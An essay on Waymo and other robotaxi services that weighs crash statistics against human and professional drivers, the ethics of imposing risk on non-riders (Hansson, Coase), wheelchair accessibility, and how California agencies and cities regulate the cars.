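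If Waymo's cars are 80 percent less likely to be in a fatal crash, showing it would take roughly 870 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would be expected to have about ten deaths and Waymo two, which is just enough to rule out chance. At 6 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total in about two years, or sooner if the fleet grows as planned. Until then, the best evidence is indirect. Three serious-injury crashes instead of 58 make a higher death rate unlikely, because most things that prevent severe crashes should prevent fatal ones too.

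### Professional drivers as the benchmark

Open Plans argues that robotaxi companies should compare themselves with professional drivers, because robotaxis compete with Uber, Lyft and taxis. The first version of its study with Hunter College found that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was one and a half times that of New York's for-hire fleet. Nessen (2026) reported in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* that this comparison was based on three Waymo crashes and 16 in New York.

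The researchers retracted this finding, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. The likely problem, as City Journal had explained, was that the comparison used two definitions of "serious injury." The figure for all New York traffic included concussions and fractures, and there were about 13 serious or fatal crashes for every fatal one. The figure for professional drivers came from a different agency, which counted only injuries that threatened life or were likely to cause long-term impairment. That ratio was about one to one, which would mean that taxi drivers' crashes hardly ever caused a serious injury without a death.

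Nessen reports that, in the revised version, Waymo had 62 percent fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles and 87 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The reduction in injury crashes is smaller than against Waymo's own benchmark. Some of that difference must come from comparing other cities with New York, where speed limits are lower.

The objection is sound in principle, because when a Waymo replaces an Uber, the change in a pedestrian's risk depends on how that Uber driver would have driven. It is less clear that professional drivers are safer than others. City Journal points out that Uber and Lyft drivers in the original study had slightly more injury crashes per mile than other New Yorkers. Sam Schwartz, who leads the Hunter programme, still believes that professionals crash less. Waymo says that no public data on taxi crashes and mileage would allow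 the comparison in the cities where it operates.

### Nobody inside to be hurt

According to Jang, 52 percent of driverless crashes involve an empty car. An empty car has no driver or passenger to injure, so a lower injury rate doesn't necessarily mean better driving.

Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, inside or outside its car. It adds that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag goes off are also down 82 percent. The airbag figure is a good answer, but counting everyone is only a partial one because a two-car crash involves fewer people when one car is empty.

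In Jang's sample of 167 driverless crashes, someone was hurt in 14 percent of those with an empty car and 44 percent of those with an occupied one. Overall, someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes, compared with 66 percent of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars account for about 42 percent of that gap.

If every Waymo had carried someone, and the empty cars' crashes had then caused injuries as often as the others, Waymo's injury rate would have been about 1.56 times as high (0.438 ÷ 0.281), and the reduction would shrink from 82 to 72 percent. This adjustment is probably too large, since cars with passengers may also drive on faster or busier roads. The objection matters little for pedestrians and cyclists, because an empty car can hurt them just as badly as a full one.

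### Who produces the data

Waymo has a conflict of interest because it supplies both its crash reports and its mileage. The crash reports are more trustworthy because federal rules require them, NHTSA can investigate a company that leaves some out, and a person injured by a Waymo has good reason to tell a lawyer or an insurer. The mileage has no comparable check, but Waymo would have had to overstate it more than fivefold to account for the whole 82 percent reduction.

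Insurance claims are useful here because other people make them. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent compared with drivers of newer cars, so newer brakes and sensors explain only a little of the result.

The weakest part of the federal data is the written account of each crash, because the company writes it. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from these accounts. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact showed that it was the automated car, but the model identified it correctly in only seven. Nearly 18 percent of the accounts of crashes with an airbag deployment did not mention the deployment. Waymo's injury and airbag rates depend mainly on separate fields in the form, which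 do record these facts. Conclusions about blame drawn from the written accounts are much less reliable.

### When extra miles offset a lower rate

The number of crashes is the crash rate multiplied by the miles driven, so the extra driving that robotaxis cause uses up some of their safety benefit. If a city moved all its driving to robotaxis, total miles rose by 15 percent and the crash rate fell by 80 percent, crashes would come to

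1.15 × 0.20 = 0.23

of the old number. They would fall by 77 percent instead of 80.

At a fifth of the human crash rate, robotaxis would have to drive more than five times the miles they replaced, an increase of over 400 percent, to increase the number of crashes. Waymo understates this threshold when it says that total miles would have to rise by more than 80 percent.

The calculation is less favourable to robotaxis when a ride replaces no driving. The next table uses Waymo's average ride in June 2026, which took 6.69 miles of driving, and the injury-crash rates of 0.67 and 3.77 per million miles. The table leaves out the risks of walking and of riding a bus.

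| What the passenger would otherwise have done | Human-driven miles replaced | Change in injury crashes per million rides |
|---|---|---|
| Taken a ride-hailing car (40% empty) | 6.48 | −20 |
| Driven their own car | 3.89 | −10 |
| Taken a bus, walked or stayed at home | 0 | +4.5 |

Robotaxis would reduce injury crashes if at least about three in ten rides replaced somebody driving their own car, even if the rest replaced no driving. Nobody has measured the true share, but it would have to be low for crashes to increase.

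Streetsblog NYC calculates that even if robotaxis cut deaths by 90 percent compared with the average driver, they would cause about 65 deaths per 100 billion passenger-miles, while public transport causes 30. Moving people from trains to robotaxis would therefore make a city somewhat less safe, and New York has far more train passengers who could switch than Phoenix does.

So far, robotaxis have had only a tiny effect on the overall safety of people outside the cars in any city. During the IIHS study, human drivers covered more than 4,000 miles in the same places for every mile Waymo drove without a driver, so a pedestrian's risk there still depended almost entirely on human drivers.

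### Harms that the averages miss

Injury rates leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. Austin's school district then reported about 20 similar cases. In December, Waymo issued a recall in the form of a software update for about 3,000 cars, but the district recorded more cases after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board began a separate investigation in January 2026.

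These cases injured no children, so they don't affect Waymo's crash rate. Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and in far greater numbers. The Austin cases are worrying because they kept happening after a fix meant for the whole fleet.

Pedestrians have also complained that robotaxis don't stop for them at marked crossings. The *Robotaxi Open Letter*, which a drivers' union wrote in 2025, lists this failure among others, and a *Washington Post* columnist filmed Waymos driving past him at a San Francisco crossing in late 2024. With seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles, such failures evidently seldom end in injury, but they still make crossing the road slower and more stressful, which crash statistics don't measure.

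The letter also mentions Waymo's recall of more than 1,200 cars in 2025, after some hit barriers such as gates and chains. NHTSA closed its investigation of those collisions that July, after Waymo changed the software.

A San Francisco cyclist sued Waymo in June 2025, alleging brain and spine injuries. According to the lawsuit, a Waymo had stopped where it blocked a bicycle lane, a passenger opened a door into the cyclist's path, and the impact threw the cyclist against a second Waymo also in the lane. Opening car doors are a familiar danger to cyclists, and Waymo's cars have a system that is supposed to warn passengers when a cyclist is approaching.

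A crash like this should appear in Waymo's figures, because the cyclist touched its cars. Waymo counts only crashes where something touches its vehicle, so its figures leave out a crash in which a cyclist swerves around a stopped Waymo and another car hits them. Police data on human drivers leave out such crashes too, so the comparison is fair. But if robotaxis stop in bicycle lanes more often than other cars do, the method will miss some of the harm. It also can't measure what happens to a patient when a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance.

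The injury figures cover only people. In October 2025, a Waymo killed KitKat, a well-known neighbourhood cat that lived at a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away. A month later, another Waymo hit a small dog in the city. Nobody can compare robotaxis with human drivers on this measure, because there is no count of the animals that either kills. A human driver, however, may notice an animal going under a stationary car and can ask a passer-by to help.

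A low average crash rate can also hide conditions in which the cars do worse. Jang describes a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which found that vehicles with automation were less likely to crash than human-driven ones in most situations, but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk. The study included ordinary cars with driver assistance, so it is weak evidence about Waymo in particular. It is still a good reason to break down Waymo's pedestrian results by light conditions once there are enough crashes.

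### Other companies and new cities

Waymo's record can't be applied to other companies. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles, ten involving Zoox and ten involving all other companies combined, but could not calculate crash rates because those companies don't publish their mileage. Jang's method doesn't need mileage. With Waymo left out, driverless cars were still the striking vehicle only about 14 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, though the sample is so small that the true figure could be as high as 45. This ratio doesn't measure how often the cars crash.

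Two robotaxi companies can have very different safety records in the same city. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom a human driver had just knocked into its path, then dragged the person about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company later admitted to filing a false report about the crash. Schwartz, quoted by Nessen, never saw a Waymo exceed the speed limit in about a dozen rides, but asks whether that would last with ten companies competing in New York.

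Even Waymo needs to drive many miles in a new city before its crash rate there is reliable. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only about 555,000 miles, over which two or three crashes would be normal. Waymo had driven 21 million miles there by June 2026 and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. None of the five areas in Waymo's results gets much snow, so the results are a weaker guide to safety in Denver.

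## May these effects be imposed on people who did not choose them?

A Waymo passenger has accepted the app's terms and paid a fare, but a cyclist next to the car has agreed to nothing and can avoid robotaxis only by staying off the streets where they drive. The software is also still under development. Hatlestad (2026) writes in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after three cars drove into a construction closure, although the company had already paused freeway service in May over the same problem. Hatlestad, a climate campaigner in San Diego, thinks we should ask who streets are for before asking whether a car can drive itself.

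### Testing in public

Stilgoe points out in *A public consultation on self-driving cars has raised important and challenging questions* that software learning to drive must practise on real roads. Part of its development therefore happens among people who are not customers. *Rejecting acceptance* criticises the usual way of consulting them, which assumes that people who hear more about the technology will accept it and then adopt it. This treats them as users rather than citizens. People who dislike a product can choose not to use it, but residents may want a say about the road outside even if they never ride.

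Marres (2020), in *Co-existence or displacement*, followed government-funded trials of self-driving vehicles in London, Milton Keynes and Coventry between 2016 and 2018. The organisers said they wanted to learn how the vehicles and other road users could share a street, but they often cleared the street first with fences and marshals, and they kept the press quiet about several tests until they were over. In Milton Keynes, a marshal asked Marres to get out of the way of a driverless pod. When Marres asked whether the pod could detect pedestrians, the marshal replied that it was carrying notable guests. Marres concludes that the trials tested the technology but not its effects on life on the street.

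Robotaxis now drive in ordinary traffic without fences, so their effects are at least visible. Residents still have little say in whether robotaxis come to their area. When Waymo applied to expand in California in January 2026, 29 organisations and individuals wrote in support and two bodies objected, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). One objector, San Diego's public transport agency, wanted cities to have a say. The commission's staff replied that they could not decide this wider policy matter through that procedure, and approved the expansion.

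Polls about riding in robotaxis tell us little about whether people consent to having them nearby. eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* reports that most Americans are unwilling to take a driverless ride, but someone who refuses to ride in a robotaxi may still prefer it to a human driver when crossing the road, and a regular passenger may object to a depot next door. A useful survey would ask people in the service area about robotaxis on their streets, and report riders and non-riders separately. Even then, riders' approval would be hard to interpret, because people who already liked the idea are more likely to have tried it.

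### Every car imposes a risk

One reply to the consent objection is that nobody consented to ordinary cars either. A person who drives to the shops slightly raises the risk of death for everyone along the route. If everyone put at risk had to agree, any resident could veto all driving in town, and anyone could stop a neighbour from heating a house with coal. Hansson (2004) calls the result "a society of stalemates" in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*.

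Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis and have tried several ways round it. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two that keep a right against risk. Under the first, a risk violates the right only above some threshold. Whether robotaxis exceed it then depends on whether we count one ride or the whole fleet. At Waymo's published rate, an average ride has roughly a 1 in 220,000 chance of involving an injury crash, which most people would ignore, but across the fleet's half a million rides a week we would expect about two such crashes. The second approach lets people impose the risk but makes them compensate those they harm. Endörfer, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, expects compensation to be an important part of any compromise over activities too beneficial to prohibit. Compensation works better for a broken leg than for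 a few seconds of delay, because finding the people delayed would cost more than paying them.

A third approach is to consider what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) contrasts two versions. John Rawls thought that such people would make the worst position as good as possible, which here might be the flat beside a depot. John Harsanyi thought they would weigh each position by the share of people in it. If one household in a thousand lived beside a depot, they would treat its lost sleep as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing sleep themselves, and cheaper rides for everyone else could easily outweigh it. According to the entry, neither version is likely to help much with real risks, because real people know where they live.

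Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, and looks for the conditions that override it. He tries out five rules, each of which repairs a fault in the one before:

1. The benefits to anyone outweigh the risk. This lets a company endanger one person to enrich another.
2. The benefits to the person at risk outweigh it. This would stop nearly all traffic, because a stranger's driving is of no use to me.
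3. People exchange the same risk and all gain. You may drive near me if I may drive near you. But this leaves out exchanges of different risks.
4. The risk belongs to a social system that works to the person's advantage. I put up with a factory whose products you use, and you put up with one whose products I use. A society could still give one class nearly all the danger and only slightly more than it would have outside society.
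5. The system must also be equitable, so that the person at risk gets a fair share of the advantages.

Hansson defends the fifth rule as a preliminary proposal. Under this rule, a robotaxi company needs a reason it can give to each person it exposes to risk, as well as a low total risk.

### Is the exchange fair?

Waymo has a fairly good justification for imposing crash risk. The old exchange of risks was already poor for people without cars, who face danger from drivers and impose very little in return. If a Waymo is much less likely to hit them than the human driver it replaces, they gain without taking a ride, which would satisfy even Hansson's second rule. This argument depends on the robotaxi replacing a human driver, and a company without a comparable safety record can't use it.

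The exchange looks much worse for the neighbours of a depot. Hansson describes a polluting factory whose profits benefit all of Sweden while the health risks fall on the people next to it. Waymo's charging lots in Santa Monica, where residents complained of noise and lights at night, serve passengers across the Los Angeles area. The neighbours also benefit from any gain in road safety, but humans still drive the vast majority of miles, so the gain for any one person is tiny and few people would choose to lose sleep for it.

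A fair share of the advantages should also include access to the rides. In spring 2025 the price-comparison app Obi found that Waymo rides in San Francisco cost about $20 on average, compared with roughly $15 on Uber or Lyft. Fares may have changed since, but at that price robotaxis are of limited use to low-income households. Smith and Wansley note that an old used car may remain cheaper for a while, although some people can't afford even that, and a robotaxi may be more reliable than a car that keeps breaking down.

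Waymo also chooses where to offer service, and outsiders can't easily check whether it leaves out poorer districts. According to Hatlestad, Waymo's reports to the state show where trips start and end and where its cars charge, but the company redacts this information from the public versions. The public therefore can't compare the districts that get rides with those that get charging lots.

### Blind passengers and wheelchair users

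Blind people often benefit from having no driver. Ride-hailing drivers sometimes refuse to take Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind when they see her guide dog, according to NOTUS's *D.C.'s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?* In November 2026 the US Justice Department sued Lyft over alleged refusals of people with service dogs or wheelchairs, and it is seeking $53 million (Boggs, 2026, *Lyft faces DOJ lawsuit seeking $53 million over treatment of disabled riders*). Three organisations for blind people supported Waymo's California expansion.

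People who can't leave their wheelchairs get much less from robotaxis. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, passengers can request an accessible vehicle in Waymo's app, but a person drives it (Waymo, *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*). In August 2026, Nevada regulators permitted Waymo to run 1,000 cars around Las Vegas before it had arranged even a human-driven accessible service there. State law requires an accessible vehicle on request, and Kelsey Brickl, who uses a powered wheelchair, petitioned the regulators to halt the rollout (Streetsblog USA, *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims*, 2026). Waymo said it would comply with the law. Nevada also approved 1,000 cars for Uber's subsidiary Aviari and 5,000 for Tesla, News From The States reports, and Brickl has found no evidence that Aviari's cars can take complex powered wheelchairs.

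Waymo told a Washington, D.C. council hearing that it doesn't make cars, and hasn't found an electric model that is fully accessible and also suits its equipment. Batteries under the floor do get in the way of ramps. But the lack of a suitable car to adapt isn't the whole explanation, since the vehicle Amazon designed specially for Zoox can't take a wheelchair either. Washington already requires taxi companies to make 20 percent of their fleets accessible. Jonathan Rogers, the city's for-hire vehicle chief, finds it ironic that small taxi businesses have to meet this rule while multinational companies say they can't. San Diego's accessibility board asks for at least 10 percent, available around the clock (San Diego AAB's *Equitable and Accessible Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026)).

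Robotaxis could leave wheelchair users with fewer rides. Washington's taxis gave more than 166,000 wheelchair-accessible rides in 2025, about 96 percent of the city's total. If both figures cover the same year, everyone else, including Uber and Lyft drivers, gave about 7,000. If robotaxis took enough ordinary passengers to put some taxis out of business, their accessible rides would be lost too. Wheelchair users would then share the streets with robotaxis while losing part of a service they already had. That would break Hansson's fifth rule, and probably the fourth.

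### The cost of delay

Supporters of robotaxis can reply that if the cars crash less than human drivers, waiting for a fairer arrangement also hurts people who never agreed to the delay, by leaving more of them exposed to human drivers. With Waymo's crash rates and half a million rides a week, a year without the service would mean roughly 520 more injury crashes if every passenger took ride-hailing instead, 260 more if they all drove themselves, and about 120 fewer if they all walked or took a bus that runs anyway. The true figure depends on the mix of these alternatives, which nobody has measured. The argument is still serious, because the victims of those crashes are as real as the people a depot keeps awake, even though we can't name them in advance.

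Hansson rejects the idea that a larger total settles the matter. He imagines a gas leak at a factory, where the manager can either send in the one available repairman, who would have a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Releasing the gas has an expected toll of ten deaths, compared with 0.9 for sending the repairman. Hansson still thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair. Many people will disagree about that case, which is far harder than most disputes over robotaxis.

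Usually the company can remove the harm and keep the safety benefit. Vacuuming cars at 3 a.m. and leaving a dispatcher on hold don't prevent crashes, so a good crash record doesn't justify either. Other cases involve a real trade-off. A reversing alarm wakes people up, but it also warns anyone behind the car. Closing a depot overnight could mean fewer rides when people are most likely to drive drunk. In these cases, the company should have to show how much the quieter option would reduce safety.

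### Who should adjust?

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harm of this kind is reciprocal. His best-known example was a confectioner whose machinery disturbed a doctor next door. Allowing the noise hurt the doctor, but stopping it would hurt the confectioner, so a court has to decide which harm to prevent. In Santa Monica, overnight charging disturbs the neighbours' sleep, but banning it would hurt Waymo and perhaps its late-night passengers. Coase would ask who can avoid the problem most cheaply. Waymo could quieten its cars or charge them elsewhere, the residents could fit thicker windows, or both sides could make changes.

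Suppose 200 neighbours each value a quiet night at $10, or $2,000 in total, and charging its cars elsewhere would cost Waymo $1,500 a night. If bargaining cost nothing, the cars would move regardless of who had the legal right. If the neighbours had a right to quiet, they could demand $2,000 a night to give it up, so Waymo would save money by charging elsewhere. If Waymo had a right to charge there, the neighbours could pay it between $1,500 and $2,000 a night to leave, and both sides would gain.

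But 200 people would have to find one another, agree on a sum and collect at least $7.50 from each person every night. Anyone who refused to pay would sleep just as well if the others paid, so many would probably refuse. The cars would then stay, even though moving them is worth $500 more than it costs. Giving the neighbours a right to quiet avoids this problem. But if moving the cars cost $3,000, Waymo would do better to pay the neighbours for their consent and stay, and a single neighbour could block the deal by demanding a huge sum. Coase knew that bargaining usually takes time and money. When it does, the decision about who has the right can determine whether the cars stay.

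Bargaining over traffic is even less realistic. If time is valued at $18 an hour, a delay of 0.6 seconds costs each person three-tenths of a cent, and reading an email about it would cost them more. Residents with small losses therefore rely on a government to act for them, as the Santa Monica neighbours did with their city.

Coase's method also leaves out fairness. Thicker windows may be the efficient solution, but that doesn't mean the residents should pay for them. The residents can say that they were there first and that the depot's benefits go mostly to others. Waymo can say that it invested in the site because the city had given it permits. On Hansson's view, the residents have the stronger claim to compensation, even if the best solution turns out to be to change their homes.

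### With no driver to talk to

A driver who waits outside a bedroom window with the headlights on will often switch them off if asked. Trevor Pinch, a sociologist whom Marres quotes, observed in 1993 that people have very little chance of negotiating with a machine or persuading it. The Los Angeles resident with Waymos outside his home had to go to the company and his councilmember, and San Francisco's emergency dispatchers waited on hold during the blackout.

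However, a driver can promise only to move one car, whereas Waymo stopped using the whole block once the Los Angeles complaint reached the right people. An injured pedestrian may also be better off with a company that has money, insurance and recordings than with an uninsured driver who flees. Having no driver does the most harm when somebody needs an answer within minutes.

Marres cites the anthropologist Lochlann Jain on how the rules of the early motor age made the driver the centre of accountability, often at the expense of pedestrians. Without a driver, blame is harder to place, because the decisions behind a crash may be spread among engineers, managers and remote assistants, none of whom was there or meant any harm. The company, however, knows far more about how its cars behave than a single driver does. A person who misses the flashing lights on a school bus has made a mistake, but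 Waymo kept its service running in Austin after repeated reports of such cases and after a software fix had failed to end them. The risk to the children then came partly from the company's decision to carry on, which it should have to justify to their parents.

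## Who has the power to regulate robotaxis, and how has it been used?

Cities in California, Texas and Florida can't decide whether robotaxis operate, how many there are or which streets they use, although people who object to a blocked street or a noisy depot usually go to their city first. State governments make most of those decisions, and Congress could take some of them away from the states. California has mostly used its powers to approve the growth of robotaxi services. The two large exceptions are its suspension of Cruise in 2023 and its November 2026 ban on Waymo's use of freeways.

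### Vehicles, drivers and passenger services

American law traditionally treats a car separately from its driver. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of responsibility: the federal government regulates vehicle design and equipment, states license drivers, and states and cities share responsibility for operations, enforcement, data and liability.

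Robotaxis don't fit this division well, because the software is both the driver and part of the vehicle. When a person drives past a stopped school bus, the police write a ticket, and the state can eventually take away the driver's licence. When Waymo's cars did the same in Atlanta and Austin, the federal regulator, NHTSA, investigated a possible defect, and Waymo issued a recall. A state that tries to correct a robotaxi's bad driving may therefore end up regulating vehicle design, which is usually a federal matter.

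Preemption means a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules. Under federal vehicle safety law, once NHTSA has set a standard for an aspect of vehicle performance, a state or city can't apply a different standard to the same aspect. NHTSA has detailed standards for brakes and lights, but it has never set a driving test for software. States can therefore require their own permits for driverless cars, at least until Congress or NHTSA acts.

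Companies usually need a further licence to carry paying passengers. Cities have long licensed taxis, but many states took over licensing app-based rides after Uber and Lyft arrived. NACTO expects states to draw on their existing laws for taxis, limousines and ride-hailing when they write rules for robotaxis, so a city that lost control over Uber may well have none over Waymo.

### What cities can do in different states

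NACTO's guide describes three common positions. In Texas and Florida, state law explicitly forbids cities to regulate any part of robotaxi testing or service, which is known as full preemption. California runs a state permit system that overrides any a city might set up. Washington and Illinois are still settling their rules, and NACTO, whose members would like authority over robotaxis, expects the two states to give cities some.

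A city that state law bars from regulating robotaxis can still enforce laws that apply to everyone. Austin, for example, has written parking tickets for Waymo's cars. But when the cars kept passing Austin's school buses, neither the city nor the school district could suspend the service. A 2025 Texas law gave that power to the state's motor vehicle department.

California's cities also control zoning and can sue over nuisances, as Santa Monica did over Waymo's charging lots. These powers work better against depots than against congestion, because a depot has a fixed address and needs a building permit, unlike an empty car driving around downtown.

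### California's two agencies

In California, a robotaxi company needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may drive on public roads. It also approves their operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the cars can handle, including the area, road types, speeds, hours and weather. The company then applies to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. The CPUC regulates it as a charter-party carrier, a legal category that also includes limousine firms.

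In the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, Commissioner Matthew Baker writes that California's regulation of passenger services is particularly meant to protect consumers and the safety of passengers and drivers, and to ensure the fitness of the companies. He doesn't include non-users in this list. A driverless company's main safety document for the CPUC is likewise called a Passenger Safety Plan.

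The DMV must ensure that the cars operate safely on public roads, including for pedestrians and other drivers. But neither agency's main job is to keep buses moving or to decide how many cars a city's streets can hold. City departments do that work, and they have no vote on the permits.

The California Public Utilities Commission allowed driverless pilot programs in 2018 and set rules for paid driverless service in 2020. If the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspends a company's permit, the company automatically loses the commission's permission to carry passengers, as Cruise did in October 2023.

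### San Francisco's attempts to gain a say

In 2023, San Francisco tried to stop the California Public Utilities Commission from letting Waymo and Cruise expand their paid services. City officials wanted the companies to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews before expanding. They won a two-month delay, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023), but the commission approved both companies on 10 August. In the approval document, it acknowledged that it was still concerned about risks to passengers and the public.

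The city then asked for a rehearing of Waymo's approval. SFMTA objected that the approval let Waymo serve the whole city with no limit on hours or fleet size, and no duty to report how often its cars interfered with traffic. It also argued that the CPUC's procedure, an advice letter in which a company asks for approval under existing rules, was too informal to establish the facts.

San Francisco took the case to court and lost. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 ruling, explains that Waymo's application met the requirements the commission had set and that the commission acted within its authority. The judges did not rule on whether unlimited robotaxis were good for the city. A city that loses such a case has to get the CPUC or the state legislature to change the rules.

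Waymo used an advice letter again for its next expansion. It applied on 28 January 2026, and CPUC staff approved the request on 14 August (CPUC, 2026). *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the approval covered more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles and added Sacramento and San Diego. San Diego's transit agency had objected to the request.

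San Francisco controls some places that Waymo wants to reach, and it has mostly used that control to let Waymo in. Mayor Daniel Lurie welcomed the cars onto the otherwise car-free part of Market Street in 2025, and the city's airport approved pick-ups and drop-offs, according to *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026). Robotaxi companies can use a city's streets without its consent, though they need an airport's consent to serve it.

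Control over access to restricted streets is probably the best bargaining power a Californian city has. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency told the California Public Utilities Commission that companies cooperate most with local agencies while they are waiting for a permit. A city could in principle require companies to share data on stopped cars as a condition of using a restricted street, but it would have to ask for the data before granting access.

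### Emergency rules

Police could always leave a parking ticket on a robotaxi, because the ticket goes to the vehicle's owner. Tickets for moving offences, such as an illegal turn, go to the driver, so police could not issue them to a driverless car. Since 1 July 2026, under a 2024 state law, Assembly Bill 1777, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can send the company a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass on to the DMV. The notice carries no automatic fine and serves mainly as evidence, since a series of notices gives the DMV grounds to restrict a permit.

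The same law introduced emergency geofencing. An emergency official can send a company an electronic boundary around an incident, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. During the blackout of December 2025, San Francisco's messages about areas to avoid didn't have this legal force. A geofence works best before the streets fill up. Once there is a jam, it can keep more cars from driving in, but cars that are already stuck can't leave.

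The Fourth of July gridlock came three days after these rules took effect. Lurie then wrote to California's transportation secretary that the state's rules don't properly cover how robotaxis behave at large planned events or in unexpected emergencies. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor asked for three things:

- a manual override that works
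- more openness from companies before, during and after major events
- proof that their systems can handle a large incident

Waymo replied that it had successfully served some of the city's biggest events and would keep working with its agencies.

Some residents wanted robotaxis kept away from big events. Bryant Walker Smith, who co-wrote *Regulating Robotaxis*, told ABC7 that this could help in the short term but not permanently, because a janitor has to get home at night and an emergency room technician has to reach the hospital. That is a fair point for a city that depends on robotaxis, but San Francisco has many other ways to get around. A one-evening ban around the Presidio would probably inconvenience few people, and would free some road space for buses.

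On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246, by state senator Dave Cortese, which meets part of the mayor's request. According to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, companies must let emergency officials shut down or move a car remotely, send a local technician when officials ask, tell cities when an outage affects their vehicles, and report response times to the state every quarter. The law also requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold an American licence. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines advise the cars rather than steer them, so whether this rule affects them presumably depends on how the state defines a remote driver.

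A company can be fined up to $10,000 for each car that blocks an emergency vehicle for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician. Other violations carry fines of up to $5,000. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) describes the fines as local penalties, and SFCTA adds that cities and counties can take companies to court. A city would therefore no longer have to wait for a state agency to act.

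The 30-minute limit is generous to companies. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance during the blackout, San Francisco's staff were still asking, 27 minutes after their first call, when help would come. If the first call counted as the request and the car moved within the next three minutes, the largest fine would not have applied. The law does not take effect until July 2028, so the city will have at least one more Fourth of July without it.

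### The CPUC's new rules

The CPUC opened a wider review of its robotaxi rules in August 2025. SFMTA asked it to address disasters early in the review. Under SFMTA's proposal, each company would have to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult local agencies about it, test it with them in exercises and update it as the fleet grew. The commission's first set of issues was more administrative, covering exemptions from vehicle rules, suspended permits, operating areas, airports, vehicles without a steering wheel and children riding alone.

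Baker's September 2026 proposal covers all of these except children. The table compares what companies and local bodies wanted on four of them. LADOT is the Los Angeles transport department.

| Issue | What companies wanted | What local bodies wanted | September proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the conditions in which cars may operate | No new disclosure, since the DMV already reviews this | Public notice of every change, and for SFCTA advance notice | Companies publish area, hours, road types, weather and speeds, and update them within a business day of a DMV-approved change |
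| Moving onto a new type of road | No new attestation | LADOT wanted a new 30-day attestation, for example for freeways | No new attestation |
| Restoring a suspended permit | Waymo wanted staff to decide | A decision by the commission itself in most cases | Staff decide but can refer difficult cases to the commission |
| Driverless pilot services at airports | Allowed with the airport's consent | The airport's written consent, posted publicly | Allowed with written consent, which the commission publishes |

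The cities got more transparency but hardly any more control. The public would learn where each company may operate only after the DMV had approved it. SFCTA had asked for advance notice, which would have given a city time to prepare its firefighters or object.

The 30-day attestation is a company's assurance that its cars have gained experience on California's roads before they carry passengers. Baker accepted Waymo's argument that a company already in service has that experience. Two months later, the DMV banned Waymo from freeways. Another 30 days of driving would probably not have helped, because Waymo had been carrying passengers on freeways for months and its cars still drove into construction zones. The ban therefore supports LADOT's request less than it seems to. A test on closed lanes and roadworks would have been more useful.

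The commission was still working on these rules on 29 October, when Uber and Lyft drivers, public employees and local officials rallied outside its meeting to demand more local control, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026) reports that by early December the commission had voted 5–0 to allow robotaxi services at airports. The vote matches the airport part of Baker's proposal and suggests that the commission adopted at least some of the rest.

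### The fight over data

Robotaxi companies report a lot of data to several agencies for different purposes. NHTSA and the DMV both receive crash reports, and the DMV also collects records of test drives in which a person had to take over. The CPUC receives quarterly figures on trips, miles and passengers, and it added reporting requirements in November 2024. These reports also include stoppage events.

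Cities don't automatically get the data that robotaxi companies give the state. SFMTA says San Francisco has no access to Waymo's detailed reports on stoppages because the company claims confidential treatment for them. The city knows that Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times in the affected area during the blackout only because Waymo volunteered the figure in a public filing. Waymo didn't say where the stops were or how long they lasted.

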